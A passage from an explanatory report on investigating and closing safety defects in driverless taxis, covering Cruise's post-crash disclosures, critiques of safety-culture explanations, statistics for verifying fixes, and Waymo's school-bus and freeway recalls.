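Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following month.

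### One bad decision or a bad culture

Cruise's staff omitted the dragging from press statements, several official briefings and two written reports. These omissions were connected. In all the briefings, staff followed the same approach of showing the video instead of describing what happened. The briefings are therefore better evidence of one bad decision that nobody challenged than of many people separately deciding to keep quiet.

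Cruise let one junior employee, a paralegal, decide whether a federal regulator needed new information in the ten-day report about the most severe accident in the company's history. Blaming the paralegal for that report would repeat the mistake of blaming only the operator in Tempe.

Cruise's decision to keep its taxis running shows more about its priorities. On 3 October, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer declined, citing the fleet's overall record, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The defect mattered only after a collision, so the relevant measure was how often the taxis behaved safely after hitting a pedestrian, not how far they had driven. This was the first time in more than five million miles that a Cruise vehicle had been involved in injuring a pedestrian, so Cruise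 had only one case to judge by, and in that case the taxi had behaved unsafely.

### What the Cruise investigations left out

The investigations by Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both excluded Cruise's safety engineering practices. Quinn Emanuel said, correctly, that engineers were better qualified to assess them, but Exponent's engineers did not do so either. Cruise also redacted parts of Exponent's report.

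As a result, the public record shows in detail who knew about the dragging but not how the dangerous design came about. It does not show whether a hazard analysis had considered a person under the taxi, who approved letting the taxi move without waiting for remote staff, or whether anyone had objected. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise's taxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged engineers to make them clear the lane quickly. That is plausible and, if true, would be strong evidence about the company's priorities, but nobody outside Cruise has been able to check it.

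Other developers lost the most from this gap. They can learn from the published reports to be franker with regulators, but to avoid a similar design error, they would also need to know which step in Cruise's engineering process should have caught the original one.

The investigation of the Tempe crash was more useful in this respect because the NTSB is independent and examined the company's safety management. But the NTSB's findings about which processes Uber lacked were firmer than its findings about why Uber had never created them.

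### Whether safety culture explains anything

Investigators can apply the label "inadequate safety culture" to almost any accident. The NTSB defines safety culture as the values, perceptions, attitudes and competencies that reflect an organisation's approach to managing safety. It judged Uber's safety culture inadequate mostly because Uber lacked risk assessment, oversight of operators and experienced safety staff. It then concluded that the culture had caused the poor risk assessment and oversight. The same facts cannot show both that the culture was bad and what it caused, unless there is other evidence of the culture.

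The NTSB found a little evidence of a weak safety culture at Uber. Uber's policy required drug tests before hiring, at random and after crashes, but the operator had never taken one, and her supervisor did not ask for one at the scene. Drugs played no part in her driving, so this lapse did not cause the crash. That makes it better evidence of culture than a lapse that contributed to the crash, because a company that neglects safety rules in general should also neglect some that are irrelevant to the crash. However, investigators who search any company for an unenforced rule will probably find one, so they would need to know how often similar companies skip their drug tests.

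The idea of safety culture still helps explain why people ignore existing processes. Uber had a rule on phone use and a drug-testing policy, and Cruise had a playbook. General Motors' 2022 annual report cited Cruise's safety management system, the kind of system the NTSB had recommended to Uber. An auditor who checked only that the documents existed might have rated Cruise highly. A narrower, more testable definition of safety culture would be what people do when a safety rule is inconvenient or the news is bad.

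A company or regulator could measure this before anything goes wrong:

| Question | How to measure it | What happened in the two cases |
|---|---|---|
| Does bad news travel? | Time from the first witness to someone who can stop the fleet | More than six hours before Cruise's first company-wide message |
| Do people follow safety rules? | Random checks, including a count of those that find nothing | Uber caught 18 operators but recorded no total |
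| Do people use the emergency plan? | Unannounced drills | Cruise's staff abandoned theirs |
| Can staff stop operations? | Number of requests to stop, and the reasons for refusing | Uber added a formal route after the crash; Cruise's leaders rejected the idea of grounding the fleet |

These measures of safety culture are useful only if they predict safety outcomes. Suppose a company has 20 similar depots, and outsiders who don't know their safety records rate the culture as good at ten and poor at the other ten. Over the next year, the good depots have 50 serious near misses and the poor ones have 80 over the same distance. The poor depots' rate is 1.6 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 2.3, so the ratings probably predicted a real difference. If the counts were instead 5 and 8 crashes, the ratio would be the same, but the interval would run from about 0.5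 to 4.9, which is too wide to show whether the ratings predicted crashes.

The near misses would have to come from sensor data rather than staff reports. Depots where people feel safe admitting mistakes will report more near misses, so counting reports could make the best depots seem the least safe.

Staff surveys are a cheaper way to measure attitudes, but their timing matters. In a 2010 meta-analysis of research on workplaces, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate, as measured by such surveys, better than the climate predicted injuries. If an investigator surveys staff after a crash and finds that they think management neglects safety, the crash may have caused that opinion. A company that wants to know whether its culture causes failures should therefore survey its staff now, write down which depots it expects to have more failures, and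 accept that it may be wrong.

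## When a defect can be closed

However well a company investigates a failure, at some point it has to decide that the work is finished. Engineers call this decision closure. In the case of the man with the shopping trolley, an engineer who marks the defect "closed" could mean any of four things:

- **The team has made the change.** Every car now runs the retrained network.
- **The team has shown that the change works.** The cars yield to people with trolleys often enough to meet the requirement.
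- **The team has looked for the same weakness elsewhere.** It has checked prams and cargo bikes, and the delivery van that uses the same network.
- **The company has corrected the safety case and the process.** It has repaired the false claim about detection and changed how it checks its data for gaps.

A defect record needs a separate date and separate evidence for each of the four steps, because a single "closed" box doesn't show which of them were done. A company can install a new network on every car without knowing whether it works, or prove that it works and never tell the team responsible for the van.

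### The states of a defect record

Companies use different names for the stages that a defect goes through. Here is one workable set:

| State | Meaning | What the record needs next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Someone has recorded the failure, but nobody knows the cause | A cause, with evidence |
| Contained | A restriction keeps the cars away from the trigger, but the defect remains | A lasting correction |
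| Changed | Every affected car has the correction | Test results that meet a standard set in advance |
| Verified | The correction works | A search for the same weakness elsewhere, and repairs to the safety case and process |
| Closed | All of this is done | Nothing, unless new evidence appears |
| Accepted | The company has decided to live with the defect | A named person's reasons and a review date |
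| Unexplained | Nobody can reproduce the failure | Another look whenever something similar happens |

A contained defect is easily mistaken for a corrected one because the failures stop in both cases. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, found that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). By 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. NHTSA recorded these changes as an interim remedy and still required an amended report describing the permanent one.

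The engineer who made a change should not close the defect. On the space mission described earlier, independent reviewers changed a quarter of the contractors' risk ratings, and contractors are unlikely to judge their own repairs more reliably. A tester from outside the team can confirm that the correction works, but someone responsible for the safety case has to confirm that its argument is correct again. A board should make the final decision on any defect that could kill. Regulators can also keep a matter open after the company considers it finished.

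The team should reopen a defect if it recurs, if a new software release affects the corrected behaviour, if the system moves to a city with different conditions, or if the tests turn out to have been faulty. When the same symptom returns, the team should reopen the original record and keep it open until it can show that the cause is different. Otherwise a manager can keep the number of reopened defects at zero by recording every recurrence as a new defect.

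### Why retraining is hard to verify

When developers fixed the overtaking bug in Baidu's Apollo, they changed one condition in a filter and could trace which code used the filter's output. Retraining can change most of a network's parameters at once, so it may also alter the network's response to scenes unrelated to the defect.

Suppose the team tests the old and retrained networks on the same recordings, all kept out of training:

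| Group | Encounters | Missed by old network | Missed by retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with trolleys | 500 | 100 | 30 |
| Cyclists | 5,000 | 20 | 45 |
| Other pedestrians | 20,000 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 25,500 | 140 | 93 |

Total misses fall by a third, but misses of cyclists more than double. To check whether the increase is due to chance, the team can compare the two networks' results on each cyclist. Suppose the retrained network misses 33 cyclists that the old one found, and finds 8 that the old one missed. If the networks were equally good at finding cyclists, each of these 41 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split this uneven would have a chance of less than 1 in 1,000, so the team has introduced a new defect while fixing the original one.

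The team needs separate results for each group, but comparing many groups can produce false alarms. If the team compares 50 groups and each comparison has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two or three groups on average will look worse by luck. The team should test those groups again on fresh recordings before it rejects the network.

The results also apply only to the network the team tested. A second training run on the same data produces a different network, which needs its own tests.

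A network can pass a replay of the original incident by memorizing that one crossing at dusk. Thousands of simulated variations provide less evidence than thousands of independent tests if they all share the same street, man and trolley. A much better test uses recordings from other streets that other people collected and the engineers have never seen.

Even a good test becomes less informative with repeated use. If engineers study the scenes that a network missed and then train on similar ones, they gradually fit the network to the test. Repeated attempts also increase the chance that an inadequate network will pass by luck. If the team submits ten inadequate networks, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

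### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose the corrected cars meet *n* people with trolleys and yield to all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is approximately *e*⁻ⁿᵖ. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *np* ≈ 3 and

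*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column below uses the earlier invented fleet, which meets 100,000 pedestrians a day, and assumes that 1 in 200 of them is pushing something large:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 months |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 months |

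Showing that a correction helped takes far less evidence than showing that it is good enough. The old network missed one in five people with trolleys, and 14 encounters without a miss are enough to rule out a rate that high. But a network that still misses one in six could also produce that result.

If one failure occurs, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the team needs about 47,000 encounters to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000. The team can't discard the failure and restart the count unless it has changed the car. It should plan for a failure, because one can occur even after a very good correction. A car that fails on average once in 100,000 encounters has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

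The encounters used as evidence for closing a defect have to be independent, so fifty camera frames of the same man count as one encounter. They also have to resemble future encounters. A summer without failures is weak evidence about how the system will perform at dusk in November. The operator also has to detect failures when they occur. If the operator detects only half of them, 30,000 encounters with no detected failures rule out only failure rates above 1 in 5,000.

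Few companies will wait 20 months to release a correction. A company can release it earlier with a restriction, such as a lower speed near crossings, and keep the defect open while it gathers the evidence.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change to one part of the software can disrupt another. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, describes how a software release dated 20 August changed the way the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that release, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software determined that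 it was blocking the bus.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to issue a correction outside the normal release schedule, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a formal recall, after the company had finished installing the correction.

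The recall form mentions "successful validation" of the correction but does not describe the tests. A school official lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and said that two or three more violations happened afterwards. Such a short test can reveal obvious mistakes, but it includes far too few encounters to show that a failure has become rare.

Austin's school district reported five violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars in the November cases may not yet have had the correction, but the December case came two weeks after Waymo had updated its whole fleet. The NTSB's investigation of Austin incidents includes two from January 2026.

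On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the remedy was in place. The agency will also examine what caused these later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and notes that opening a query is not a finding that the remedy failed.

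The remedy may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The cars had the faulty release for about two months before the correction, and NHTSA may have counted incidents over a much longer period afterwards. The rate could have fallen by three-quarters and most incidents would still have come after the correction. But the recall form described a specific behaviour and an update that addressed it, so people expected the incidents to stop, not just become less frequent. Either the correction did not fully work or something else also caused the cars to pass school buses.

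Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. It had linked 12 citations received between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the original behaviour. At that pace, it would have received roughly 30 more during the school terms between the end of March and early November 2026. If Waymo's statement is true, it is strong evidence that something improved, although citations also depend on bus cameras and local police. Waymo and NHTSA could both be right if the November 2025 update was inadequate and later changes worked.

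### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

The freeway case has a longer history of corrections followed by recurrences:

| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Passed ramp-closure signs and entered roadworks in Phoenix, in six events | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into roadworks in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
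| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo installed new software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed lanes in eight incidents | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |
| 19 November | | Waymo filed a second freeway recall |

The entries up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on 2 July. The report attributes the events to cars that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. These defects need different fixes, because a car that doesn't recognise roadworks needs better perception, while one that recognises them and drives in to avoid something else needs different priorities. The June software addressed both defects and made cars slow down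 when they detected that they might be in roadworks. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures better and give cars more remote help.

After the May events, Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". The return to freeways on 25 June was premature by that standard because, given what happened in the autumn, Waymo either had not identified all the causes or had not addressed them adequately. The software may still have been an improvement.

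The second recall lists no incident between the return to freeways and 1 October, a gap of 98 days. If none occurred, a company that closes defects after 90 days without a recurrence would have closed this one. A period without incidents is weak evidence that a defect is fixed unless one knows how many road closures the cars encountered during it.

The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That wording describes containment more than a cure. Three entries in the next three days show that the update did not end the problem, but they do not show that it made the problem worse. If the earlier pace of eight in 37 days had continued and the entries were independent, the chance of three or more would have been only about 3 percent. But several cars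 can follow the same route into the same closure, so the three entries may amount to one event. The chance of at least one event at the old pace was nearly 50 percent.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles found an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing Waymo cars' repeated entries into active roadworks despite corrective actions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). A Waymo car had also tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The department said three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), but the recall notice lists three entries on 9 November. These may be separate events, or one of the dates may be wrong.

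Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was relying on keeping its cars off freeways (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so the defect is contained in the sense used above.

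Waymo's other recall that day, which concerned intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand, was at a different stage. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before the recall began. It is not public whether anyone outside Waymo has verified the change.

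### How many vehicles

Reports of these cases give several different vehicle counts, mostly because they refer to different actions:

| Action | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | About 2,000 (NHTSA's early estimate) |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 |
| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 |
| Freeway recall, June 2026 | 3,871 |
| Freeway recall, November 2026 | 4,488 |

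The main conflict is in the last row. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles, but that is the figure from the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system. The November recalls cover the fifth and sixth. The query covers fewer vehicles than the school-bus recall it examines, possibly because some of those cars have left service.

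### What the recurrences mean

Waymo calls its November recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety, which is partly right. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must by law report it, and if it owns the fleet, the recall can consist of a software update and a form. A company that files many recalls may be looking harder for defects than its competitors. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event before anyone had issued a citation for such an event.

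In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin school district argued instead that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The letter described a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. California's regulator also emphasised recurrence. On this reading, Waymo keeps correcting the latest version of a failure and missing the root cause.

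A defect can recur even after engineers have found its cause. They may have corrected it incompletely, a later release may have undone the correction, or a second cause may be producing the same symptom. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause, but it is blank in both the school-bus filing and the June freeway filing, so outsiders have only the descriptions elsewhere on the forms. For school buses, these descriptions clearly explain one mechanism but not the later incidents. For freeways, the critics who say the cause was missed have the better case, because similar failures followed the changes made in April, June and November.

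These recalls may share one underlying weakness. Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses all involve someone temporarily changing the normal rules of the road. Perhaps Waymo's software gives too much weight to the road's permanent layout and rules, and too little to such changes. This is only a guess, and one can always find a common theme in a few failures after the fact. But Waymo could test it by staging other temporary changes, such as a steward directing cars away from a street market.

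Waymo's best evidence for the safety of its fleet is its crash record. Rivers reports the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That difference matters a great deal in deciding whether the cars should be on the road.

Waymo's figure for the reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers cannot show whether the company has fixed the freeway defect. Waymo was already giving this figure in September, before the autumn incidents. Even with later data, a rare defect would barely change it. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 50. If its cars then entered closed lanes and seriously injured road workers in five more crashes, the reduction would fall from 95 percent to 94.5 percent.

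The absence of injuries so far is also weak evidence. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. Even if all 11 were independent, the exact form of the calculation above would rule out only injury rates above about 24 percent per entry. The record is therefore still consistent with an injury in one of every five entries, which would be an unacceptable rate.

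Waymo could reasonably reply that a ban also does harm, because some passengers will instead ride with human drivers, who crash more often. That argument concerns whether to restrict the cars while the defect remains. Road workers are the people most exposed to the defect, and they gain little from safer taxi rides. A regulator can protect them by barring Waymo from freeways without stopping its service in cities.

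### Causes that recur across different accidents

The search for the same weakness elsewhere should include failures that look different. *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020) studied eight mishaps, from the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 to the loss of the SpaceShipTwo rocket plane in 2014. It identified 180 causes from the original investigations and sorted them into types, 25 of which occurred more than once. Inadequate technical controls and risk management contributed to all eight mishaps, incomplete procedures to seven, and failures to learn from earlier lessons to six.

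These results call for some caution because a category as broad as inadequate risk management fits almost any accident, much as "inadequate requirements" does. Barth and colleagues also did not compare the mishaps with successful flights, which may have had many of the same weaknesses. The narrower findings are more useful. For example, of the 16 weaknesses in technical controls and risk management, six were inadequate safety reviews or hazard analyses and four were inadequate readiness reviews, and a company can check for both before its next launch.

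The study quotes a 1993 review of incidents during the preparation of Space Shuttles for flight. The reviewers concluded that most incidents were one-of-a-kind events and symptoms of more fundamental problems, so specific fixes would probably do little to reduce the number or severity of future incidents. This applies only partly to driverless cars. A technician's exact mistake may never happen again, but thousands of cars with the same software can repeat a failure every day until someone corrects it. Their developers need to fix the specific defect and also look for its underlying cause.

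Two of NASA's examples show how a lesson can fail to reach the people who need it. In 1966, a year before the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, equipment for an Apollo cabin caught fire during a test in pure oxygen, but the report was classified. Hearings after the Apollo 1 fire found that the safety organisation at Kennedy Space Center was not getting test procedures in time to review them. The same problem affected preparations for the first Shuttle flight in 1981, when three technicians died after entering a compartment that lacked oxygen. Barth and colleagues could not tell whether the issue had been lost between the two programmes or NASA had tried a correction that did not work. They could have told from a closure record that named the correction and gave the evidence for it.
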